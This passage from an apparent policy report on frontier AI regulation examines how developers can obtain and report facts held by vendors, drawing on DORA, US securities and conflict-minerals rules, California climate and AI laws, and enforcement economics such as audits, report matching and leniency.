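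If the law requires every customer to obtain the same clause, a cloud company cannot refuse one of them without losing them all. DORA relies on this, and it will probably work because the customers are an entire financial sector. Frontier developers are far fewer. If a supplier refuses the clause, a developer that cannot find enough chips elsewhere might have to choose between breaking the law and stopping its training run. The law should therefore also require the supplier to agree. Article 25(4) is better than DORA's contract rules in this respect because it addresses both parties.

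Lost records are the hardest problem to fix afterwards. A developer may be able to rebuild an energy figure from its own chip data and the site's overhead factor in a neighbouring month, as long as it labels the result an estimate, but it cannot rebuild a lost intrusion log. Records therefore have to be protected in advance, with a second copy and a rule that any alarm or request halts scheduled deletion. Contracts should also provide for a vendor's insolvency. DORA requires terms that let a financial firm recover its data if its supplier becomes insolvent, and a similar clause would have saved the bankrupt crawling contractor's list of domains.

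### Making vendors report directly

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed collecting information directly from computing suppliers. It based two rules on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), appeared in January and would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to tell the department when they knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The rule would not have covered American developers renting the same machines.

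According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness that something was highly probable, and a regulator could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. Even so, a cloud company with no business reason to examine its customers' jobs might not have known.

The proposal also covered foreign resellers, which buy computing power from a US company and rent it to others. It would in effect have imposed a flow-down clause, requiring resellers to report their foreign customers' training runs to the US company. The US company would have passed these reports to the department and would have had to stop supplying any reseller that did not provide them. Companies had commented on an earlier notice, which covered identity checks and restrictions on customers but not reports on AI training. Most worried about substantial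 costs, some predicted that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, and others doubted that identity checks would stop determined attackers.

The second proposal, in the Federal Register (2024) of 11 September, covered both developers and companies with large computing clusters. Developers would have reported every quarter on their training, security measures and safety tests. Anyone that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would have reported its location and total computing power. Both groups would have included their plans for the next six months, and the department would have kept the reports confidential.

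Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the reporting thresholds as more than 10²⁶ operations for a model and, for a cluster with fast connections between its machines, at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at the threshold could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or 29 days at 40% of that speed. The cluster reports would therefore have shown the department where a reportable model could be trained. The basic notification did not require an owner to list what its customers were training, but the department planned to send follow-up questions and could have asked about this.

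Neither rule appears to have taken effect. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists the January proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rulemaking tracker FR Tracker still listed the September proposal as a proposed rule in February 2026. Commerce could return more easily to the identity checks in the January proposal, because they also rest on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. The department can also sometimes collect information without a standing rule. In January 2024, before it proposed quarterly reports, it sent developers a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness for national defence.

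### Which design suits which fact

The company that knows a fact best should report it. For example, the cloud company should report electricity use, and the developer should report the share of computing that went to automated research. It is harder to decide who should report incidents in an outside test, because the evaluator has the logs but may need the developer's knowledge of the model to determine whether the model deceived anyone. An evaluator that reports directly should briefly describe the events without drawing a legal conclusion.

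Contracts can bind vendors outside a legislature's jurisdiction. Okoro and Radeljić describe how AI Act requirements reach companies outside the Act's scope through questionnaires, audit clauses and supplier codes. A labelling firm in Nairobi may have to answer a developer's questions even if no European official could compel it to. But only the developer can enforce that contract, and it has little reason to if it would rather not know the answers. A regulator with direct powers can inspect or fine a vendor regardless of what the developer wants, at least within the regulator's own jurisdiction.

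Either system could burden small vendors. For example, if a labelling firm spent $4,000 answering each client's questions and would spend $20,000 a year on its own filing, including legal advice, direct reporting would be cheaper for the firm only if it had more than five clients. Most of the filing cost is fixed, and a cloud company could easily afford it. This favours requiring direct reports only from vendors above a certain size and using a standard questionnaire for the rest.

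Direct reporting by vendors also creates duplicates. If a developer and its cloud company both report 25.9 gigawatt-hours for one training run, the regulator could mistakenly count 51.8. An identification number for each run would prevent this and let the regulator check the two reports against each other. But without a common definition of energy use, the figures may differ only because one company included cooling and the other did not.

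DORA combines both designs. Financial firms must have the required contract terms and registers, and European authorities directly oversee the suppliers that many of those firms depend on. By November 2025 the authorities had designated 19 such suppliers, including major cloud companies, according to the compliance writer Leung (2026). The authorities can demand documents, inspect premises and impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of annual turnover, or roughly $500 million for a supplier with a turnover of $100 billion. Financial firms can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Inspections outside the EU require the supplier's consent and no objection from the country's authorities.

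A frontier AI law could copy this division of labour on a smaller scale. Developers would keep a register of the vendors whose records their reports depend on, and would include the required terms in their contracts with those vendors. The largest cloud companies would file a few facts directly with the regulator, such as the energy and computing power used in training runs above the threshold. Small vendors would answer only to their clients, but the regulator could question any vendor on the register. The law would make either the developer or the vendor responsible for reporting each fact, and the other would cite that filing instead of repeating it. A developer that notices a mistake in a vendor's figure should still have to correct it, much as DORA leaves financial firms fully responsible for their own compliance when they use outside services.

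Evaluators need separate treatment because their clients can replace them. An evaluator that volunteers to notify the regulator of incidents may lose work to one that does not. If every evaluator had to send the same short notice to the developer and the regulator simultaneously, a developer could not avoid the notice by hiring a more discreet firm. The developer could still avoid it by testing in-house, so developers would also have to report the same kinds of incidents from their own tests.

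## How a documented search can earn legal protection

Good contracts and direct reporting will not produce every fact. A supplier may refuse to share information, go bankrupt or delete its logs, leaving the developer to file an incomplete report. If the law punishes the developer despite its search, the money spent searching was wasted, and the developer may not search next year. But excusing every missing fact would give developers no reason to search.

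A process-based safe harbour protects a developer that has followed stated steps, whatever the result. It matters when a report requires a fact that the developer does not have but a vendor may have. The developer takes the steps listed in the law, such as searching its own files, writing to the vendor and trying again after a refusal. It keeps a diligence record of what it asked, whom it asked and when, what it received and what it did next. The developer then states in its report what is missing and why. In return, the regulator cannot penalise it for the missing fact. The developer loses this protection if it already knew the fact, lied about its search or left out a required step.

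Among AI rules, the EU's "best efforts" exception for the training data of older models comes closest to protecting developers who document a search, but it does not list any steps for them to follow. US securities law has had a fuller version of this protection since the 1940s.

### Omitting a fact that someone else holds

A company that offers securities to the American public must first register them and disclose many facts about itself. Rule 409, reproduced in eCFR's *Information unknown or not reasonably available*, limits this duty to information that is "known or reasonably available" to the company. The company may omit a fact that is neither if getting it would take unreasonable effort or expense, or if the fact "rests peculiarly within the knowledge" of someone not affiliated with the company.

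A company that omits the information must still give whatever it has on the subject, or can get without unreasonable effort or expense, and name the sources. It must also either show that getting the missing information would take unreasonable effort or expense, or state that it has no affiliation with the outsider who has the information and report the result of requesting it. A company that never asked has no result to report, so it cannot use the second explanation.

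Rule 12b-21 extends this to the annual and quarterly reports of listed companies, which are the model for ARI's filings. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) states the rule's conditions in the same words.

Hostile takeovers show how Rule 409 works when a source is unwilling to provide information. A bidder that offers its own shares as payment has to describe the target company in its prospectus, but the target's managers do not want to help. The bidder asks them for the information anyway. If they refuse or do not respond, the bidder says so in the prospectus and relies on what the target has already published.

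A developer could treat an uncooperative cloud company in much the same way, but not if it trains in its own group's data centres, because companies under common control are affiliates. The case is harder when a developer's largest investor also supplies its computing power, because the developer would have to work out whether the investor controls it.

Rule 409 does not specify whom to ask, how specific the request must be, how long to wait or what records to keep, so one vague email and a one-line refusal might be enough to satisfy it. These gaps matter less in securities law, where investors can sue over misleading omissions and the banks that sell the shares make their own inquiries. A confidential filing about a frontier model lacks these checks, so an AI version of the rule would have to specify the search in more detail.

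A related rule for corporate bonds, in FindLaw's *Information unknown or not reasonably available*, requires a filer that cannot get a fact after "reasonable investigation" to describe the nature of the investigation, not only its result. The filer may also disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of information that comes from outsiders. Under a similar provision, a developer could pass on a cloud company's meter reading, labelled as the cloud company's own, without vouching for it.

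### Ten years of conflict-minerals reports

The largest test of documented searching involved tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were profiting from trade in these metals, and in 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to require companies to report where their metals came from. The first reports were due in 2014. Most of the companies buy finished parts, and there may be several other firms between them and the mine.

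Under the commission's rule, a company whose products need one of the metals starts with a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The inquiry must be honest and reasonably designed, but the company does not need an answer from every supplier as long as it does not ignore warning signs. If it has no reason to believe that the metals came from Congo or its neighbours, it only has to file a short description of the inquiry. Otherwise it must carry out due diligence on the source and the chain of custody, following a recognised framework, and file a longer report. *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* (Kavanagh) notes that a company faces no sanction for discovering that its purchases supported conflict and only has to report it. A company that searches properly and finds nothing has also complied.

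Companies did take the steps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a sample of the first filings and estimated that 99% of companies had made origin inquiries (GAO, 2015). Circuits Assembly's *Most Companies Unable to Determine Source of Conflict Minerals* adds that 96% had surveyed their suppliers, but only about 47% received responses, some of them incomplete. Two-thirds of the companies could not determine whether their metals came from the region. Another 24% concluded that their metals did not come from there, and 4% concluded that they did.

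GAO repeated the exercise for a decade. GAO's *Insights from Company Disclosures and Agency Actions* and *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) cover the second year of filings. For 2016, IR Global's *Conflict Mineral Disclosures Show Improvements in Determining Origin, GAO Says* reports the results of the inquiries, and Lumb (2017) reports the results of the due diligence. The later estimates below are from GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) and *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The final survey used a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings.

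| Year of filing | Inquiry gave at least a preliminary answer on origin | Source still unknown after due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| **2014** | 30% | 67% (of all companies filing) |
| **2015** | 49% | 67% |
| **2016** | 49% | 55% |
| **2020** | 58% | 44% |
| **2023** | 63% | 62% |

The inquiries improved, mostly in the second year, but due diligence shows no lasting improvement. The share of companies that still could not establish the source after due diligence fell until 2020, but it was 53% in 2022, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, and higher still in 2023. These estimates can be off by as much as ten percentage points, and in 2020 another 18% of the companies doing due diligence did not report a clear conclusion. The flat trend may also hide some progress, since better inquiries may have settled the easy cases early and left the hard ones for due diligence.

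The searches did worst on the question Congress cared about most, whether armed groups had profited. GAO estimated that 97% of the companies doing due diligence in 2015 could not tell. According to Lumb, the figure for 2016 was about 99%.

Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, studied all of the first year's filings, not a sample. Of more than 1,300 companies, almost 80% could not determine the country of origin, and only 1% could certify with confidence that their products were free of conflict minerals. GAO's figure of 67% may be lower because it reflects a different question, since a company can sometimes rule out Congo without knowing which country its tin came from. Companies with large and widely dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. Apple dealt with at least 200 suppliers and 242 smelters and refineries,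 according to Kim and Davis's later article, *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals* (2017).

Even ten years of data cannot show whether a company that failed to find a source searched carelessly or was unlucky. A company that sent a form letter and never followed up could truthfully report that it was "unable to determine" the source, and so could one that telephoned every smelter. Nelson (2020) describes a similar problem in GAO's finding that fewer companies were reporting, after due diligence, that their minerals came from the region. The number fell to 17% of the companies that had done due diligence, and it was unclear why. Companies might have changed their suppliers or only their wording.

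Due diligence has also been close to voluntary for much of this time. After a court struck down part of the rule, the commission's staff announced in 2017 that they would not recommend action against companies that reported only on their origin inquiry. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that some relief remains in effect, though companies must still try in good faith to find the country of origin. Even so, GAO estimated that 78% of the companies that made an inquiry in 2020 went on to conduct due diligence. Perhaps they already had the staff and software, or their customers expected it.

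These results are probably too pessimistic as a forecast for AI energy data. A cloud company reads its own meter, so the developer can ask it directly, and the person who receives the question can look up the answer. The results fit training data better, because a broker may have bought an archive from an aggregator that bought it from publishers. With a duty to ask about that data, developers could easily spend ten years honestly reporting that nobody knows the answer.

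The companies that made progress had help from the rule itself and from shared tools. According to GAO's last report, people in the industry credit the rule with encouraging companies to trace the chain of custody, and many companies used tools such as standard supplier surveys and smelter audits. One smelter audit can provide information to hundreds of customers. An audit of a large cloud company or data broker could do the same for AI developers.

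Although records improved, GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that it was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. The commission disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. A regulator that wants to prevent AI incidents should not assume that a full set of diligence records will prevent them.

### Forgiving a wrong estimate

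California's SB 253, a 2023 climate law, protects companies in a different way. It requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse-gas emissions. From 2027, they must also report emissions from elsewhere in their supply chains, known as scope 3. When a developer rents its computing power, emissions from the electricity used in a training run will usually count as scope 3.

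The legislature knew that companies would have to rely on other firms for scope 3 emissions figures, so a company faces no penalty for a misstatement about them if it had a reasonable basis for the figure and disclosed it in good faith. Until 2030, it can be penalized over scope 3 only for failing to file. It may also use secondary data, such as industry averages.

Rule 409 allows a company to leave a gap and explain it, whereas SB 253 calls for a number and protects the company if that number is wrong. SB 253's approach works better for energy use, because a developer can nearly always estimate it. It makes no sense for an evaluator's incident logs, where an estimated number of intrusions would help nobody. With an explained gap, the regulator would at least know what to look for.

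SB 253 does not require a developer to ask its supplier for data in order to be protected. A developer could multiply its chips' consumption by an industry average every year and never ask its cloud company for the actual figure. A court might eventually decide that an average is not a reasonable basis when the supplier would have provided a reading for free. That argument fails in the first years, when any filing is enough to avoid a penalty.

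### What AI rules offer in return for compliance

The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories less protection than a safe harbour would. Under the AI Act, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. Following such a standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, but following the code does not, and under the code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still has considerable practical benefits, because the European Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments and must take those commitments into account if it sets a fine. Companies that did not sign have to demonstrate compliance some other way.

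The form lets a signatory enter "N/A" for energy when a supplier has withheld critical information. The signatory can then argue that it complied with the code, without having to show that it ever contacted the supplier. The Commission could easily ask for the correspondence, but the form contains no warning to keep it.

California came close to a much stronger protection with SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Under the March 2025 version, private organisations designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that companies with immunity have less reason to be careful, and that injured people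 would bear losses they had not caused. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations, and that each organisation would audit its own independence.

By May the defence had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025). A victim could have overcome this with evidence of carelessness. The bill stalled in committee that month and returned after legislators had rebuilt it around standards for auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analyses a draft from June 2026. That draft had no certificate that protected a developer, but it provided that failing to meet one of the new standards would not by itself create liability.

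The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, audits are voluntary, and an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A jury could give the audit some weight, or very little if the auditor never looked at what the developer's vendors knew. Senator McNerney's office expects the law to take effect on 1 January, but the state agency has until January 2028 to set out who qualifies as an independent verification organisation. The law concerns claims by people who have suffered harm and has no provision on penalties for an incomplete report.

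ARI's blueprint rejects safe harbours. Neither complying with the federal rules nor passing an examination would create any "immunity, safe harbor, or presumption against liability" under state law. But the blueprint would still protect a developer that finds and corrects errors in its own filings in good faith, and it would not penalize any developer for a truthful disclosure alone.

These promises would give developers much of the protection of a safe harbour for vendor-held information. "Our contractor refused to give us its review rates" is a truthful disclosure, and if the contractor relents a month later, the developer can amend its filing and still be protected. Without protection for corrections, a late answer from a vendor would create legal risk, and a careful lawyer might advise the developer to stop asking once it had filed. But ARI does not make either promise depend on a search.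 A developer that truthfully reports "unknown" without having asked anyone would seem to have the same protection as one that asked three times.

The Californian committee's argument against immunity is persuasive for lawsuits by injured people, who had no say in how the developer searched, but much weaker for penalties over an entry missing from a report. A safe harbour limited to those penalties would leave every victim's claim intact and would be compatible with ARI's position on state liability.

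| Rule | What a company must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules 409 and 12b-21** | Give what it can get, explain the gap and, if an outsider has the fact, report the result of a request | It may omit the fact |
| **Conflict-minerals rule** | Inquire into origin, carry out due diligence where required, and report | It complies even if the origin stays unknown |
| **California SB 253** | Report supply-chain emissions in good faith and with a reasonable basis | No penalty for a wrong figure |
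| **EU Code of Practice** | Keep the code's commitments | A way to demonstrate compliance, though not conclusive |
| **California SB 813, as signed** | Undergo a voluntary audit to a recognised standard | Evidence in a lawsuit over harm, though not conclusive |
| **ARI blueprint** | Disclose truthfully and correct errors in good faith | No penalty for the disclosure or the corrected error |

### A diligence record for a missing energy figure

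Suppose a legislature adopts a version of Rule 409 for frontier developers and adds a list of steps. A developer trains a model on 10,000 rented chips from 1 January to 31 March 2027, and must report by 30 June how much electricity the site used for the run. As in the earlier example, the chips used 21.6 gigawatt-hours, and the site's overhead factor could be anything from 1.1 to 1.4. This time the cloud supplier will not help at any price. The developer's record might contain the following.

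| Date | What happened | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **5 April** | It searches its own files and asks its infrastructure, purchasing and finance teams for any site readings. They have none, and the contract gives no right to them. | The contract, the chips' power data, the names of those asked and their answers |
| **12 April** | It asks the supplier for the hall's total electricity use and the part used by chips, from 1 January to 31 March. | The request, its recipients and proof of delivery |
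| **26 April** | It has no reply, so it writes again and telephones the supplier's energy manager. | The second request and a note of the call |
| **3 May** | The supplier refuses because the totals would reveal how much other tenants use. | The refusal, with the name and position of whoever wrote it |
| **7 May** | It asks for the overhead factor alone, suggests that an auditor certify it, and offers to pay up to $15,000. | The offer, and the reason for the limit |
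| **21 May** | The supplier refuses again but points to its published company-wide factor of 1.2. | The reply and the published figure |
| **28 May** | It looks for public records on the site, finds none and prepares an estimate. | A list of the places searched, and the calculation |
| **4 June** | A named manager approves the entry and sets a date for the next request. | The signed approval and the date |

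The report needs only a few sentences. The developer states that it does not know the site's metered consumption. It names the supplier, confirms that the two companies are not affiliated, and gives the dates of the two refusals and the reason for them. It then reports an estimate of 21.6 × 1.2 = 25.9 gigawatt-hours, with a range of 23.8 to 30.2, and explains that the factor of 1.2 is an average for all the supplier's sites.

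The 7 May entry is the most important in the file. A developer that stopped at the first refusal would have accepted an objection about other tenants that it could have answered. The price limit also shows where the developer thinks expense becomes unreasonable. Because $15,000 is very small compared with the site's electricity bill for the run, a regulator might want a better reason for that limit than its being a round number.

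Suppose a newspaper later reveals that the site's true factor was 1.35, which means the run used 29.2 gigawatt-hours. The developer should correct its report, but it keeps its protection because it gave the best figure it could get, disclosed the range and named the company that had the answer.

The result changes if one of the developer's engineers had been watching the hall's overhead factor on a dashboard since February. In that case the company had the fact, even if nobody who wrote the report knew it. If the developer never asked the infrastructure team, it skipped a step and should lose its protection for this entry. If it did ask and the engineer forgot, a prompt correction seems enough. If someone told the engineer to keep quiet, the entry of 5 April is a false statement, which is far more serious than a missing figure.

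A record for incident logs would need to contain different information, because the developer has nothing on which to base an estimate. If an evaluator withholds the network logs for 1,000 test runs, the report should give the number and dates of those runs, what the developer's own transcripts show about them, and whether the evaluator has confirmed that it still has the logs. On the first day, the developer should also ask the evaluator to suspend any scheduled deletion.

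### Searches that exist only on paper

One objection is that companies will produce the file without doing the search. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made a more general version of this argument in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often reduces a company's liability if it has internal compliance structures, such as codes of conduct and training programmes, but Krawiec found growing evidence that these do little to deter misconduct and may exist mainly for appearance. Companies then spend money on programmes that do not work, and the law deters them less because it accepts the programmes as proof of effort.

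A diligence record is open to the same abuse. The developer can send its request to a billing address that nobody reads, or ask for "all relevant environmental information" in the hope of a confused reply, and then record the lack of a useful answer as the result of its search. The conflict-minerals reports show nearly universal inquiries and mostly empty results. That pattern fits Krawiec's account, but it fits an honest search among unhelpful suppliers equally well.

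Specifying the steps of a search makes it harder to fake. A rule could require the developer to name the exact record and period, write to someone with authority over that record, follow up within two weeks, and offer a narrower alternative if the vendor gives a reason for refusing. A clerk could check each step against the file. But the developer's lawyers can complete the list without caring about the answer, and a list written for energy meters may not suit the records that matter in three years. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. Specified steps mainly help honest developers, who learn in advance how much searching is enough.

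Checks with vendors are more promising, because the developer does not control the vendor's copy of the correspondence. An official could select some of the refusals in a developer's file and ask each vendor whether the request arrived, who answered it, whether the record exists, and whether the vendor would have released it in another form. This would immediately reveal a request sent to a dead address, or a vendor that was willing to provide the overhead factor but was asked only for raw meter readings.

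A vendor can help a developer avoid reporting information by refusing to provide it. For example, a manager at the developer could tell an evaluator that a refusal would be convenient, and receive one in writing the next day. This is a real danger with small evaluators that depend on one or two developers for most of their income. It is less likely with a large cloud company, whose staff would have to lie to a government to help one customer hide an unfavorable figure.

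An expiry date would keep a company from filing the same refusal every year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. A refusal could likewise lapse after a year or when the contract comes up for renewal, whichever is sooner. A developer that renewed without asking for a clause on meter readings would then struggle to claim that it could not obtain them. The conflict-minerals rule originally had a similar limit, which let companies describe their products as "DRC conflict undeterminable" for only two years, or four if they were small. The court decision and the staff's response to it left that limit with little effect, and companies were still reporting unknown origins in 2023.

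Protection should also end where the developer knows of a specific gap. If an engineer at the evaluator tells one of the developer's employees over lunch that a test reached the internet, the developer can no longer rely on a general answer of "nothing to report" and has to ask about that test. This rule could lead developers to discourage informal conversations with vendors. The required steps can partly offset that incentive if they include questioning the developer's own staff who work with the vendor, and if a developer that skips the steps loses protection.

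Even with these safeguards, some developers will make only a token search and receive protection they do not deserve. When a conflict-minerals report ended with an unknown smelter abroad, American officials had nobody to question. An AI filing that lacks the requested information is more useful to the public if the law requires it to name the vendor and describe the missing record, because a regulator with powers over the vendor can then request the record.

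## Enforcing the duty when omissions cannot be seen

Two developers could each file a statement that they know of no incident in any outside evaluator's test environment. One might have written to all six of its evaluators and followed up on two late replies, while the other wrote to none. An official who has only the filings cannot tell which developer asked, and may never learn of an alarming log that an evaluator holds. The regulator cannot directly check whether a filing left out something a vendor knew, but it is much easier to check whether the developer sent a letter.

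### Punishing the missing request

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the usual condition for a fine to deter someone who weighs only costs and benefits:

p × F > g,

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, F is the fine, and g is the gain from breaking the rule.

Take the developer from the earlier example, for which asking an evaluator and disclosing the answer costs $70,000 more, on average, than staying ignorant. Suppose the law fines it $1 million if it omits a reportable fact that it should have obtained. It pays only if an adverse fact exists, which has a probability of 0.2, and the fact later surfaces, which has a probability of, say, 0.05. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10,000, so the developer does not ask. The fine would have to exceed $7 million to change its mind. (The small chance of exposure also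 takes about $5,000 off the gain from silence, which the example ignores.)

Now suppose the law punishes the missing request instead. Every year the regulator picks one developer in ten at random, reads its log of requests to vendors, and always notices if a required request is missing. The expected fine is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, so the developer asks. The fine is the same as before, and the regulator still doesn't know what the evaluator knows. Any audit rate above 7% would be enough to make the developer ask.

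By Becker's logic, the regulator could save money by auditing one developer in a hundred and fining it $10 million, because the expected fine would again be $100,000. But a court may be reluctant to fine a company $10 million over one unsent email, and a careful developer that had sent the email but lost its copy would pay the same fine.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) supplies the justification for judging a developer by its correspondence, even though the public cares about the missing fact. In his model, an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries and has to base pay on results, which also depend on luck. Holmström found that pay should also depend on a second signal, such as a supervisor's impression, whenever that signal carries information about effort that the results do not, even if the signal is noisy.

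In the invented case, the result is almost no evidence of whether a developer searched. Suppose half of all developers search. If a year passes and no omitted fact surfaces, the chance that a given developer searched rises only from 50% to 50.3%, because 99% of developers that did not search also go a year without an omitted fact surfacing. Suppose an official then finds a dated second letter from the developer to a vendor that had ignored the first, and that 90% of developers that searched would have such a letter but only 10% of the others would. The chance that this developer searched is now about 90%.

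Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) later showed that strong incentives for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest, which makes it risky to rely on such signals. Once developers know that officials look for second letters, they will all send them, and the letters will stop being good evidence.

### How a developer could beat the audit

The cheapest way for a developer to evade the duty is to make an insincere request. Suppose that sending a vague email to the wrong department costs $2,000, and that an auditor recognises such an email as a sham 30% of the time. If one developer in ten is audited, the expected cost of the sham is $2,000 + 0.1 × 0.3 × $1 million = $32,000, which is less than the $70,000 cost of a real request. To make the sham cost more than a real request, auditors would have to recognise more than 68% of shams, or audit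 about 23% of developers.

A developer can also forge entries. An auditor who only reads the file will miss a competent forgery, so somebody has to contact the vendors. If ten of the 100 requests in a file are forged and the auditor calls the vendors named in 20 requests chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one forgery is about 90%. If only one is forged, the chance is 20%.

A worse problem is that a developer may make an honest request and then hide the answer. The $70,000 figure assumes that the developer obeys the law once it has the answer. But disclosing an adverse answer costs $500,000, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, or an expected fine of $100,000. If the law punishes failing to ask and hiding the answer equally, a purely calculating developer would therefore ask, benefit from the knowledge and conceal the reply. To make disclosure worthwhile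 at that audit rate, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $5 million.

The last weakness is a fine capped too low. If an adverse answer would delay a launch at a cost of $50 million, the expected cost of asking rises from $70,000 to about $10 million. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would not ask even if the regulator were certain to detect the omission.

Auditing one developer in ten each year also makes little sense when there are so few. With five developers, that is one audit every two years. The regulator could instead visit all five every year and check a random tenth of each developer's entries. For the developer in the earlier example, with 150 vendors and ten questions for each, that means checking 150 of 1,500 entries. Each missing request would still have a 10% chance of discovery, and if the developer had skipped 30, the regulator would have about a 96%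 chance of finding at least one. At two hours an entry, this would take 300 hours per developer, which is modest even for a small agency.

### Matching filings against vendors' records

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who leave things out of their returns. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority to study more than 40,000 income-tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

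Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority. Audits found that taxpayers evaded almost no tax on such income but left out roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on the rest, where there was little to correct.

If a large cloud company reported a training run's electricity use directly to the regulator, the developer would gain nothing by leaving the figure out of its own report. Matching reports in this way does not require many firms. It could also cover developers' requests for information. Each large vendor could file a yearly list of the dates on which developers had asked it for reportable facts, and any request that appeared only on that list or only in the developer's log would need an explanation.

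The Danish result applies less well to evaluators. An employer has its own reasons to record wages accurately, whereas an evaluator with two clients has a strong reason to keep both happy. Many facts also have no second source, such as the share of a developer's computing that went to autonomous research.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied firms in Ecuador that the tax authority had told about gaps between their declared revenue and other parties' records. The firms raised their declared revenue, but for each extra dollar they also claimed 96 cents more in costs, which the authority could not check as easily against other records. The government therefore collected little additional tax. A regulator that checked only energy figures this way might likewise get accurate energy figures but poor answers about automated research and incidents.

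### Auditors that developers do not choose

Somebody has to read the logs, and an auditor hired by the developer may be too lenient. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the state's regulator and 473 plants.

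About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although independent measurements were often above it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the trial changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

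No AI law in force or due to take effect goes this far. From January 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill described earlier, has similar rules for its annual audits. Under both texts, though, the developer picks the auditor and can replace a strict one the following year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

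ARI's blueprint comes closer to the Gujarat design. Government examiners would conduct all the examinations at first. If enough private verifiers became available, each developer would have two for every area of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. The government would always conduct some examinations itself, so it could compare its results with the verifiers'. These comparisons would serve much the same purpose as the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

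Random assignment is harder with frontier AI because few firms have the expertise. If only three are qualified and one of them also consults for the developer, only two can be in the draw. A central fund is easy to copy, and so are repeat checks, since a second auditor can call the same vendor about the same letter. Hidden answers are harder to address. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two infeasible for now.

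*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes a companion experiment in Gujarat in which doubling the inspections of some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, barely improved compliance. The paper estimates that inspections officials targeted themselves reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Officials who audit AI developers should therefore keep some of their time for the vendors and tests that worry them, in addition to the random sample.

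### Leniency for developers that own up

A regulator can avoid some of these audits by setting lower fines for companies that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this need not weaken deterrence if the reduced fine is about equal to the expected fine for staying quiet.

In the example, a developer that has not asked its evaluator expects to pay $100,000. If the regulator offers a fixed charge of $90,000 to any developer that admits this before an audit, that developer saves $10,000 by confessing. A developer that is still deciding will ask, because asking costs only $70,000. If the charge were only $30,000, developers could save $40,000 each year by skipping the request and confessing. The regulator can set a lower charge if a confession obliges the developer to send the request at once, but only if the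 vendor has not deleted the log in the meantime.

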